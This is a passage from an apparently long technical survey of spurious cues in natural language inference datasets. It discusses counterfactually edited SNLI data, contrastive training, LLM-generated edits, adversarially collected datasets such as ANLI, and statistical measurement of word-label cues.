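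Kaushik and colleagues sampled 2,500 SNLI pairs, split equally among the three labels. Workers wrote four edited versions of each pair, two by changing the hypothesis to fit each of the other labels and two by changing the premise in the same way. In pilot studies, each edit took about four minutes. Three other workers checked every edit, and the researchers settled disagreements. They kept a pair only if all four edits were valid, and so discarded about 9% of the data. The resulting training set has 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones.

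The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on this set and on ordinary SNLI pairs:

| Training data | Original test pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 original pairs | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| The same pairs and their edits (8.3k) | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Ordinary pairs (8.3k) | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Ordinary pairs (500k) | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

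Training BERT on the edited set instead of the same number of ordinary pairs raised its accuracy on edited premises by 20 points and lowered it on original pairs by about 4. Even half a million ordinary pairs helped much less on the edited premises. But the training and test edits came from the same pool of workers following the same instructions, so BERT may partly have learned how these workers edit, a weakness that inoculation shares.

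Training on one kind of edit also did little to improve accuracy on the other. After training on premise edits alone, BERT scored 50.1% on edited hypotheses, lower than after training on the 1,666 original pairs. This is probably because premise edits without their originals reverse the old cues. For example, a hypothesis with "nobody" that was originally labeled a contradiction then appears only with the label entailment or neutral.

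A hypothesis-only classifier trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0% on the original test pairs but 15.4% on the edited premises. When the classifier is right about an original pair, it must be wrong about both premise edits, and when it is wrong about the original, it is right about one of the two. Its expected accuracy on the edits is therefore (100 − 69.0)/2 = 15.5%.

After training on the 8.3k original and edited pairs, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 44.0% on original pairs, compared with 60.2% after training on 8.3k ordinary pairs. Always choosing the most common label scores 34.7%, so the edits removed most of the hypothesis cues but not all. Kaushik and colleagues attributed the remaining signal mainly to the original pairs, since the score fell to 32.4% without them. But the rewritten hypotheses are a more likely source, because each appears with one label, while each original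 hypothesis appears with all three and so gives no signal overall.

The team tested on text from other sources only in a parallel experiment on review sentiment. BERT trained on film reviews and their edited versions scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained on the same number of unedited film reviews.

### Edited pairs compared with new ordinary pairs

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran the missing test for NLI in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, training RoBERTa on Kaushik and colleagues' 8.3k pairs (originals and edits combined), on 8.3k ordinary SNLI pairs, or on the 1.7k originals alone. They drew five samples of ordinary pairs and trained on each set 20 times, varying the learning rate, batch size and random seed.

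On MNLI, adding edited pairs to the originals improved results, but adding new ordinary pairs helped just as much. Huang and colleagues also cited evidence that workers take about as long to edit a pair as to write a new one. If so, in their view, there is no obvious value in paying crowdworkers for edits to use as training data.

They suggested that edited data is less varied because most of each edited sentence repeats the original. The edited set has 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set and 21,500 in the originals. These counts fit the MNLI results only loosely, because the ordinary set has many more distinct sequences than the edited set but gave similar accuracy.

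MNLI is also an imperfect test of whether edits remove shortcuts, because it contains hypothesis cues like those in SNLI. Relying on those cues also raises a model's MNLI score, so the edits could reduce that reliance without improving the score.

On the stress tests, the edited and ordinary sets gave similar scores in most categories. On the negation test, however, RoBERTa did worse when trained on the edited set than on either the ordinary set or the 1.7k originals alone. The edited set contains all of those originals, so adding the edits lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction. On HANS, all their models scored below 3%, so the edits did not correct the overlap rule.

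### What the edits leave out

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation for these results. In the paper's example, the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is an entailment, and changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it a contradiction. The word "two" appears in both versions, so this edit gives a model no reason to use it. Yet changing "two" to "three" would also produce a contradiction. An edit makes every unchanged word look irrelevant, including words that matter in other pairs.

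Joshi and He formalised this with a simple linear model. The label *y* is 1 or −1, and each example has valid features, whose relation to the label always holds, and spurious features, whose relation to it holds only in the training data. Every feature equals *y* times a fixed mean, plus noise of variance 1. The squared means of the valid features add to 1, as do those of the spurious features. Let *a* be the edited features' share of the valid features' sum of squared means.

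The model predicts *y* as a weighted sum of the features. Its error is the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of an ideal model, which uses all the valid features and none of the spurious ones:

| Training data | Features the model uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | All features, valid and spurious | 1/6 |
| Edits to every valid feature | All valid features | 0 |
| Edits to some valid features | Only the edited ones | (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)) |

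Incomplete edits give a higher error than no edits when *a* is below 1/2. At *a* = 1/4, the error is 0.30 with edits and 0.17 without. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.77, but their proof treats edited and unedited valid features as uncorrelated in the test data, although both depend on the label. Including that correlation gives the formula in the table and the lower threshold of 1/2. Their main point still holds, but edits have to miss more of the valid features before they do harm.

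To test the idea on real text, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs plus one edit of each, all of the same type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on a similar number of ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on each type of edit, averaged over five samples of the training data:

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
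|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.1% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 69.1% | 66.8% | 63.6% |
| Word replacements | 81.8% | 74.0% | 74.9% | 72.4% | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Insertions | 71.1% | 79.0% | 71.7% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 68.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.2% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 70.4% |

The results of training on insertions fit Joshi and He's theory well. Accuracy rose by about 8 points on insertions but fell by 4 on word replacements and by 9 on negation, though the negation test has only 80 examples. The results of training on word replacements do not fit the theory. In the main experiment, which used one sample of the data, training on these edits did worse than training on ordinary pairs on all five other types. Over five samples it did better on every type, so the earlier result was probably due to chance in the sampling.

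The harm also depends on how much of the training data is edited. Joshi and He found no consistent harm when they trained on 7,000 examples and only 10% of them were edited. They suggested that the ordinary pairs had kept the model from relying too much on one type of edit.

A wider variety of edits seems to help, since accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. But collecting more edits did not add variety quickly enough, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary pairs gave better results. Results also differed by model. BERT was about as accurate on MNLI when trained on edited pairs (60.2%) as on ordinary pairs (59.7%), while RoBERTa was less accurate when trained on edited pairs (70.0% compared with 73.8%). This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that better pretrained models learn more from the rare useful examples in ordinary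 data.

Joshi and He also found that edits can strengthen existing cues. Among pairs with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis, contradictions made up a larger share of the edited data than of the originals. Workers seem to have often added a negation to create a contradiction. Among pairs where over 90% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, entailments also made up a larger share of the edited data.

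Joshi and He tested models on MNLI pairs that have a negation word in the hypothesis but are not contradictions. Models trained on edited pairs got 55.7% of them right, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary pairs. This is better evidence for Huang and colleagues' suspicion than the negation stress test, where Naik and colleagues found that the added phrase mostly led models to answer neutral.

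### Changing the loss

Joshi and He recommended more varied edits and suggested looking for a training method that would stop models from relying too heavily on the edited words. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed such a method in *PairCFR*.

The usual loss causes part of the problem. Suppose there are two labels, 1 and 0, and the model calculates the probability of label 1 from a weighted sum of two features. The edited feature is 1 in the original pair, whose label is 1, and −1 in the edited pair, whose label is 0. The unchanged feature has the same value *u* in both. If the model gives label 1 a probability of *p* for the original and *q* for the edit, one training step changes the weights in proportion to

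edited feature: (1 − *p*) + *q*

unchanged feature: (1 − *p* − *q*) × *u*.

An untrained model gives both pairs a probability of about 0.5. Their updates therefore add up to increase the weight of the edited feature, but cancel out for the unchanged feature, whose weight stays the same.

Qiu and colleagues added a *contrastive loss*, which rewards a model for giving similar internal representations to examples with the same label and different ones to examples with different labels. For an example *i*, it is

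−average over *p* of log [ exp(*s*ᵢₚ/τ) / (exp(*s*ᵢₚ/τ) + Σₙ exp(*s*ᵢₙ/τ)) ].

Here *p* is another example in the batch with the same label as *i*, *n* runs over the examples with a different label, *s* is the similarity of two representations, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss separates them. Each original shares a batch with its edits, so the model still has to use the edited words. But the batch also contains unrelated pairs, and the model has to use other words as well to tell those apart. The full training loss is a weighted average of this loss and the usual one.

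The next table gives RoBERTa's accuracy, averaged over seven runs. Every method used the same number of training examples. In the second row, the added examples are paraphrases instead of edits, made by translating sentences into another language and back.

| Training | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched | Negation test | Word overlap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, usual loss | 70.4% | 71.3% | 52.5% | 61.8% |
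| Ordinary pairs and paraphrases, with contrastive loss | 70.8% | 72.1% | 56.9% | 62.2% |
| Edited pairs, usual loss | 70.4% | 70.8% | 45.8% | 64.8% |
| Edited pairs, PairCFR | 71.8% | 72.1% | 55.2% | 65.9% |

PairCFR reversed the drop in negation test scores that the edits had caused. Most of this recovery came from putting originals and edits in the same batch, which raised the score to 54.4% even with the usual loss. BERT benefited less, as its negation score rose from 35.4% to 39.2% with PairCFR, still slightly below the 41.0% it reached with ordinary pairs.

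The second row is the most useful comparison for judging the edits. RoBERTa trained with paraphrases and a contrastive loss, but no edits, did about as well as PairCFR on MNLI and the negation test. The edits' only sizeable advantage was nearly 4 points on the word overlap test. A better loss makes edited data safer to use, but these results give little reason to collect such data for RoBERTa.

### Edits written by language models

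Language models can write many more edits than crowdworkers can, and perhaps more varied ones. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, used GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Divide an SNLI premise into phrases and blank out one phrase at a time.
2. Ask GPT-3 to fill the blank so that the unchanged hypothesis gets a chosen new label.
3. Discard edits that copy the prompt, overlap too much with the hypothesis or rely on common negation words. Then use another NLI model, the *teacher*, to measure how much the edit raises the probability of the new label, and keep the most convincing edits.

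With *P* as the original premise, *P*′ as the edited one, *H* as the hypothesis and *l*′ as the new label, the teacher's measure is

Δ = *p*(*l*′ | *P*′, *H*) − *p*(*l*′ | *P*, *H*).

Crowdworkers judged that 83.1% of a sample of the filtered edits had the intended label, about the same as for human edits (82.6%). GPT-3 was worse at writing contradictions, often producing neutral pairs instead. Its edits were much less repetitive than the human ones (0.23 versus 0.79 on a measure of shared wording).

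Chen and colleagues trained the larger version of RoBERTa on several sets:

| Training data | Pairs | Stress tests | HANS | MNLI Hard, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 69.5% | 65.8% | 78.0% |
| Part of SNLI and human edits | 108,330 | 71.3% | 65.5% | 79.0% |
| Part of SNLI and DISCO | 165,418 | 77.0% | 70.1% | 80.5% |
| DISCO alone | 75,000 | 76.3% | 70.7% | 79.2% |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 72.4% | 73.1% | 78.5% |

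The comparison with human edits is unfair because DISCO added about eight times as many pairs. Training on DISCO alone, with about a seventh as much data as SNLI, gave better results than training on all of SNLI on the stress tests and slightly better results on MNLI Hard, but worse results on HANS. The amount of data can't explain the two improvements.

However, the edits may not fully explain DISCO's results. Chen and colleagues started from SNLI pairs that *Dataset Cartography*'s method had marked as ambiguous, and such pairs may be better training data even without edits. The teacher that chose which edits to keep was also a strong NLI model, and its choices may have transferred some of its ability to the models trained on them. An experiment with the same starting pairs and no edits would have separated these explanations.

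Chen and colleagues also measured consistency, which is how often a model labels both a pair and its edited version correctly. On pairs from the Hard part of SNLI that GPT-3 had edited, the model trained with DISCO scored 60.3% and the model trained with human edits scored 54.1%. On pairs edited by people, the scores were 64.1% and 63.6%. DISCO's advantage shrank from 6.2 points to 0.5 when the test edits came from a different source than its training edits.

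Requiring edits to be small may limit their variety. For sentiment classification, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) found that larger machine-written changes led to better results than minimal human edits in some settings. The paper did not test this on NLI.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) aimed its edits at particular cues. It scored two-word phrases by how strongly they predicted a label in SNLI, then selected pairs whose hypotheses contained the highest-scoring phrases, such as "nobody is". GPT-5-mini edited the premises of these pairs to change their labels. The edited pairs stayed in the data only if both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved them.

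Román Jaimes first trained a small ELECTRA model on SNLI, then trained it further on 14,631 such pairs and their edits, with these results:

| Further training | SNLI accuracy | Consistency on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Originals and edits only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Originals and edits mixed with ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in a fresh sample of ordinary pairs on every training pass prevented most of the drop in performance on SNLI, which supports Rozen and colleagues' advice to train on both kinds of data together.

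The rise in consistency is much weaker evidence. The test consists of 468 pairs from SNLI's validation set and their edits, so it doesn't reuse training pairs. But Román Jaimes made the test edits with the same procedure as the training edits, including the same choice of cues and the same models to write and check the edits, and reported no results on a test from another source.

The training and test edits therefore share patterns that a model can learn. None of the edits turns a pair into a neutral one, so only a sixth of the edited test set is neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. A model can therefore improve its score by answering neutral less often. The edits were also checked under instructions to assume that anything a premise doesn't mention is absent from the scene. Under this rule, some pairs that many readers would call neutral become contradictions. Some of the 17.5-point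 gain may come from learning this rule.

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which models trained on edits from a language model labeled human-annotated counterfactual pairs. On XNLI, a multilingual NLI dataset, adding the machine-written edits generally made the models less robust, most consistently in English. But training on edits in several languages at once helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

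## Collecting examples that defeat a current model

Edited pairs keep most of the original pairs' wording. In *model-in-the-loop collection*, people instead write new examples, which a model answers live, and keep trying until it gets one wrong. The writers look for anything that makes the model fail, so nobody has to identify a shortcut in advance. The examples the model gets wrong can form a test suite and help train the next model, which the writers then target.

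### How people wrote Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues used this method in *Adversarial NLI* to build a dataset of the same name (ANLI). Each of its three rounds had four steps:

1. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk receives a short passage, which serves as the premise, and one of the three labels. The worker writes a hypothesis to fit that label.
2. The target model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability it gave to each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.
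3. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why it may have failed, and two other people label the pair. If they disagree, a third person breaks the tie.
4. The researchers train a new model on the data collected so far and use it as the next target.

In one example, the premise is that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, whereas ranged weapons act at a distance. A worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the premise, but the model predicted "entailment".

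| Round | Target model | Target's training data | Source of premises | Training pairs | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT (larger version) | SNLI, MNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa (larger version) | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa (larger version) | The same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides and an older NLI dataset | 100,459 | 8.6% |

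In rounds 2 and 3 of collecting Adversarial NLI (ANLI), workers faced several RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds. One was picked at random for each turn so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. Fooling the target became harder, with workers averaging 6.4 attempts per premise in these rounds, up from 3.4 in round 1.

Having other people check the examples was essential. They confirmed 62% of the model's apparent errors in round 1, but only about half in rounds 2 and 3. As a target model improves, more of its disagreements with the writers occur because the writer was wrong or the label was debatable.

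ANLI's development and test sets, with 3,200 pairs each, contain only confirmed model errors. The training set also includes pairs that did not fool the model, and the team did not check all of the training labels.

### What training on ANLI changed

The table shows how RoBERTa's accuracy changed as Nie and colleagues added each round to its training data. Random guessing scores 33% on ANLI. An asterisk marks a round whose writers were trying to fool models trained on the same data.

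| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| The same, FEVER and round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3%* | 22.0% | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| The same and round 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4%* | 92.9% | 91.0% |
| The same and round 3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |

Each round's training data greatly improved scores on that round's own test. The table shows less clearly whether it helped with later rounds, because the scores with asterisks are low by design. BERT was not a target after round 1, so its scores on later rounds are a fairer measure. Adding the first two rounds to its training data raised its round 3 score from 28.8% to 33.4%, which is still no better than guessing.

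Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with ANLI, keeping the total size the same. RoBERTa gained between 9 and 28 points on the three rounds of ANLI, while its SNLI and MNLI scores changed by at most half a point. The team concluded that adversarial data is more efficient than ordinary data. The results support this for ANLI, but on SNLI and MNLI the two kinds of data were about equally useful.

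The stress tests give a more independent check. Adding ANLI to SNLI, MNLI and FEVER raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and on antonyms from 81.6% to 85.9%. The large gain on numerical reasoning is plausible because many of ANLI's examples involve dates and ages. RoBERTa's accuracy barely changed on negation (61.9% to 62.2%) and word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%), although the paper describes ANLI as particularly useful for those two tests.

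ANLI also contains cues of its own. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on ANLI scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5% on the three rounds. The same kind of model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored only between 29% and 33%, so the giveaway words from those datasets no longer helped. This is expected, because a target model that relied on those words would label such pairs correctly, which would keep them out of the test. The selection can't remove cues that the target hasn't yet learned.

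These scores make the results on rounds 2 and 3 look much less impressive. With all the training data, RoBERTa scored 48.9% and 44.4% when it saw the premise, and 46.3% and 42.8% when it didn't. Nie and colleagues attribute the small gap to the difficulty of the test. They note that RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone reached 86.3% on MNLI, so the data must teach something useful about inference. They may be right on both points, but most of RoBERTa's improvement on the two later rounds could still have come from learning how ANLI's writers phrase their hypotheses.

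### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Nie and colleagues ran only three rounds, which cannot show what happens in the long run, and they did not collect ordinary pairs for the same premises as a comparison. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes a small experiment that ran more rounds and included that comparison. It was partly a response to a 2021 experiment on question answering, in which one round of adversarial collection improved accuracy only on adversarial tests.

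The team chose ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the family of the physicist Michael Faraday. Three separate groups of crowdworkers wrote hypotheses about them for 20 rounds. One group worked without a model. The second tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout, and the third tried to fool one that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 passed a check by other workers. The only labels were entailed and not entailed.

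For the test, eight researchers wrote another 1,000 pairs about the same paragraphs without consulting a model. The team removed 21 ambiguous pairs, and crowdworkers got 93.2% of the rest right.

After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was still the most accurate, as it had been early on. By round 20 the order had reversed. The model trained on examples written against the updated target reached 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which must therefore have been about 79% accurate. The model trained on examples written against the fixed target scored in between. All three differences were statistically significant.

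Wallace and colleagues' explanation is that an improving target forces writers to keep finding new kinds of example. Workers fooled the fixed model at a fairly constant rate but fooled the updated one less and less often. The resulting datasets also differ in the ways this explanation predicts:

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of hypothesis, in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
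| Distinct two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity of each hypothesis to its closest match | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Entailed share of pairs with over 90% word overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The evidence that the pairs written against the updated model are more varied is fairly good, but the evidence that they contain fewer hypothesis cues is weaker than it looks. About 54.6% of these pairs are not entailed, compared with 58.5% of the ordinary pairs, so always guessing the more common label scores higher on the ordinary data. The hypothesis-only model beats that baseline by about 17 points on the ordinary pairs and 15 on the pairs written against the updated model. Because there are hundreds of hypotheses about each paragraph, some of that advantage may come from facts about Faraday that the model learned from other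 hypotheses, rather than from writing habits. No experiment varied one property at a time, so it's also unclear which of these differences made the final model better.

An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues judged the extra cost worthwhile because the benefit of adding ordinary examples soon levelled off.

The improvement did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On HANS and the mismatched half of MNLI, all three final models did about as well as the RoBERTa model they started from, so twenty rounds of collection did not visibly weaken the overlap shortcut. Ten premises may be too few, and we cannot tell from this experiment what the same procedure would achieve with thousands.

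### Examples aimed at one model

Choosing examples that a model gets wrong puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of the pairs that people write, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made from the first model's mistakes, the first scores 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally good. If the two models always make the same mistakes, both score 0%.

ANLI appears to be closer to the second case, with most of its difficulty not peculiar to the models it was written against. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI. About half scored no better than chance on round 1. On rounds 2 and 3, most did no better than chance, except for the largest versions of DeBERTa, an encoder model newer than RoBERTa. GPT-3,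 which Nie and colleagues' writers did not write examples against, also did barely better than chance in 2020 when prompted with a few examples.

RoBERTa, the model annotators tried to fool in rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, scored well below chance on both test sets, so a weaker model that guessed at random would have beaten it. ANLI's test sets can therefore show that these pairs are hard for a model, but they are a poor way to rank RoBERTa against other models.

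Phang and colleagues drew no strong conclusion about examples collected by people, because only two of their models had served as targets. Their larger experiments used models to filter existing test sets, which severely distorted the results. After they filtered MNLI with their strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and the models' ranking changed greatly depending on which model did the filtering. Filtering also favoured pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed. ANLI has some protection against this because other people checked its examples. Phang and colleagues advise researchers not to judge how hard an adversarial test is by the score of the model it was aimed at.

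Wallace and colleagues tested the same concern for training data by training ALBERT, an encoder model that had not been a target, on each of their three datasets. It scored 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the data written against the fixed RoBERTa and 85.8% with the data written against the updated one. The 2.7-point gain from ordinary data to data written against the updated target was roughly half of RoBERTa's. Some of the benefit seems specific to the model in the loop, but a good part carries over to another model.

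Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, propose putting several different models in the loop. Dynabench, a web platform for collecting data this way, continued ANLI with a fourth round that targeted two models with different architectures. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, compared models' predictions on ANLI and found a correlation of 0.70 between the RoBERTa models from rounds 2 and 3. This suggests that mixing architectures should help, since a group of RoBERTa models adds limited variety. Kiela and colleagues concede that no group of current models can stand in for future ones. They assume that today's models, taken together, are good enough for their mistakes to indicate what is generally difficult.

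### Whether writers keep to a few tricks

If a certain kind of hypothesis fools the model, a worker paid for each success has every reason to write more of them. To see what ANLI's writers had done, one of the researchers on Williams, Thrush and Kiela's project spent several hundred hours coding all 3,200 development pairs by the reasoning they require. A second expert coded 200 of them, and the two agreed on 92% of the decisions about the main categories. A pair can belong to more than one category:

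| Reasoning required | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inferences, such as negation and comparison | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out who or what a word refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Word order, implied meaning and wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside knowledge or plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

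Williams, Thrush and Kiela expected writers to settle on whatever fooled the current target, then move on once the next target had trained on those examples. The drop in numerical examples seems to fit this expectation, but it could also come from the new kinds of text introduced in round 3. Numbers matter in 39.7% of the Wikipedia pairs, compared with 17.2% of the news pairs and 3.5% of the fiction pairs. The Wikipedia figure appears to cover all three rounds. If so, numbers still mattered in about 40% of round 3's 200 Wikipedia pairs, as in round 1. The new sources would then explain the whole drop, and writers would have kept using numerical examples even after two rounds of training on them.

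The objection is therefore partly right, since writers kept using numbers where the passages contained them. But ANLI contains more than one or two tricks, as every category in the table accounts for at least a fifth of each round. We can't tell from these percentages whether ANLI is narrower than MNLI, because the researchers did not code MNLI in the same way.

Wallace and colleagues measured how similar the hypotheses in each set were to one another. Those written against the fixed model were slightly more alike than ordinary ones (41.9 versus 41.2), though this difference may be noise. Those written against the updated model were less alike (39.5). The difference between the fixed-model and updated-model sets is statistically significant, and it supports the view that retraining between rounds keeps writers from repeating themselves.

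### Failing a model and covering the task

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial tests on more general grounds. They argue that a benchmark should cover everything the task requires, and that collecting examples that a model gets wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for this. For example, if the target model handles passives perfectly, no pair that depends on a passive will enter the test, so a later model could get every passive wrong without lowering its score.

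Such a test also favors models that differ from the target, whether or not they are better. In the earlier example of two equally good models, the second scored 90% only because its mistakes were absent from the test. Bowman and Dahl suggest that researchers could exploit this by pretraining a new model on text that was not in the target's training data, so that its mistakes would be less like the target's.

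Kiela and colleagues' answer is to keep the results of every round, as software developers keep old tests after writing new ones. They also recommend using any good fixed test set. Keeping every round would catch a model that had lost abilities earlier targets had learned. It does not fully answer Bowman and Dahl, because every round would omit what the first target could already do, and only an ordinary test set would cover that.

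Both sides see a role for ordinary and adversarial examples. Kiela and colleagues accept that purely adversarial collection risks unnatural data, and would ideally combine it with ordinary text, preferably naturally occurring. They give adversarial results more weight because they care most about a system's worst-case behavior, which matters if people rely on the system for something critical. Bowman and Dahl would keep an ordinary benchmark for routine use and add occasional contests that measure how hard it is to write valid examples that fool each of several systems.

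A contest of this kind is fairer than a fixed adversarial test because every model faces examples written to defeat it. ANLI's collection produced a rough version of this measurement. On Wikipedia passages, the rate of confirmed model errors fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2 and 6.9% in round 3. But these rates also depend on the writers' skill and effort, and the team raised the writers' pay as the rounds became harder. A fair contest would need the same writers and the same pay for every model.

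Changing the test every round also makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, addressed this by having researchers submit the models themselves to Dynabench, which can run them on its own data and let people try to fool them. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a framework for setting up new tasks on the platform. Cost is another obstacle. According to Kiela and colleagues, creating and checking a pair cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MNLI and $1.00 for ANLI. They expect the price to rise as models improve, but think a longer-lasting benchmark may still be good value.

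### Language models as the writers

Workers took a median of about two minutes to find each confirmed error in round 1 of ANLI, and over three minutes in round 2. Language models can write hypotheses far faster, and recent projects use them to generate adversarial examples. *VAULT* (2025) combines a language model with retrieved text to produce adversarial updates for NLI models. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) gives a language model an SNLI premise and a label and asks for one short hypothesis, much as SNLI's instructions did.

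*Learning What to Fail On* also limits the randomness of the language model's output, to keep the adversarial patterns consistent from one iteration to the next. This makes the process easier to control but may reduce variety, which Wallace and colleagues consider the main reason their human writers succeeded. If the language model's hypotheses are as repetitive as those that Proebsting and Poliak collected, retraining the target model on them may not help much.

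A language model can also write difficult examples without a target model. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to change the hypotheses of 1,500 SNLI test pairs to fit each of the other two labels, producing 3,000 edited pairs. The researchers considered checking the new labels with an NLI model but judged Gemini's edits reliable after a manual review.

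Wrong labels are a bigger danger when examples are collected against a target model, because a mislabelled pair looks like it fooled the target whenever the target answers correctly. Suppose a language model writes the hypotheses and mislabels 5% of them, and the target gives the true label for about 95% of pairs, whether or not they are mislabelled. Then about half of the target's apparent errors are labelling mistakes by the language model, the same proportion that failed the human check in ANLI's later rounds.

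## Filtering, generating and selecting training data

Existing datasets and language models can supply far more NLI pairs than are needed to train one model, so researchers can choose which pairs to use. They may leave out pairs that strengthen the link between a cue and a label, or favour pairs that are difficult for a model. To do the first, they need to measure how strongly the cue predicts the label.

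### Measuring a cue

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used a standard statistical test. Suppose a word appears in *n* examples, a share *p* of them have a particular label, and the share expected by chance is *p*₀. Then

z = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

The denominator is the typical size of a chance difference between *p* and *p*₀. For example, if a word appeared in 900 hypotheses and 40% of them were contradictions, when a third would be expected, the difference would be 6.7 percentage points. A typical chance difference would be 1.6 points, so *z* would be about 4.2.

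The score depends on both how often a word appears and how one-sided it is. Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words only by one-sidedness, which puts rare giveaways such as "nobody" high on the list. A word that appears in 10 hypotheses, all contradictions, has a *z* of 4.5, close to that of the invented word, which affects 90 times as many pairs.

SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so a few would get high scores by chance. Gardner and colleagues allowed for this by setting a strict threshold, equivalent to a *z* of about 5. The invented word falls below this threshold. It would have to appear in over 1,200 hypotheses, still at 40%, to pass. Many SNLI words passed, including very common ones like "for" and "to". These two had the highest scores for neutral, probably because workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose.

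To see whether models learn these weaker cues, the team gave a version of ALBERT fine-tuned on SNLI a single word as one sentence and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest. ALBERT's average probability for the label was higher with the high-scoring words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the team acknowledged. The result is good evidence that ALBERT had learned the associations, but not of how much they affect its answers to ordinary sentence pairs.

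Collecting more data in the same way does not remove a cue. Imagine a task with two labels and a writer who thinks of a word equally often for each, but discards a fraction *r* of the examples that combine it with the second label. The first label's share among the remaining examples is

1 / (2 − *r*),

which is two-thirds when *r* is one-half, whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a million. Meanwhile *z* grows with the square root of *n*, so larger datasets contain more detectable cues. A small dataset can also look clean merely because it is small. Gardner and colleagues therefore compared samples of equal size when they tested the SNLI pairs that *Dataset Cartography*'s method marks as ambiguous, meaning that the model's probability for the correct label varied a lot during training. The ambiguous pairs had far fewer cues than a random sample.

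Under this test, any link between a single word and a label counts as a fault. Gardner and colleagues defend this by arguing that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" usually signals praise in a film review, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

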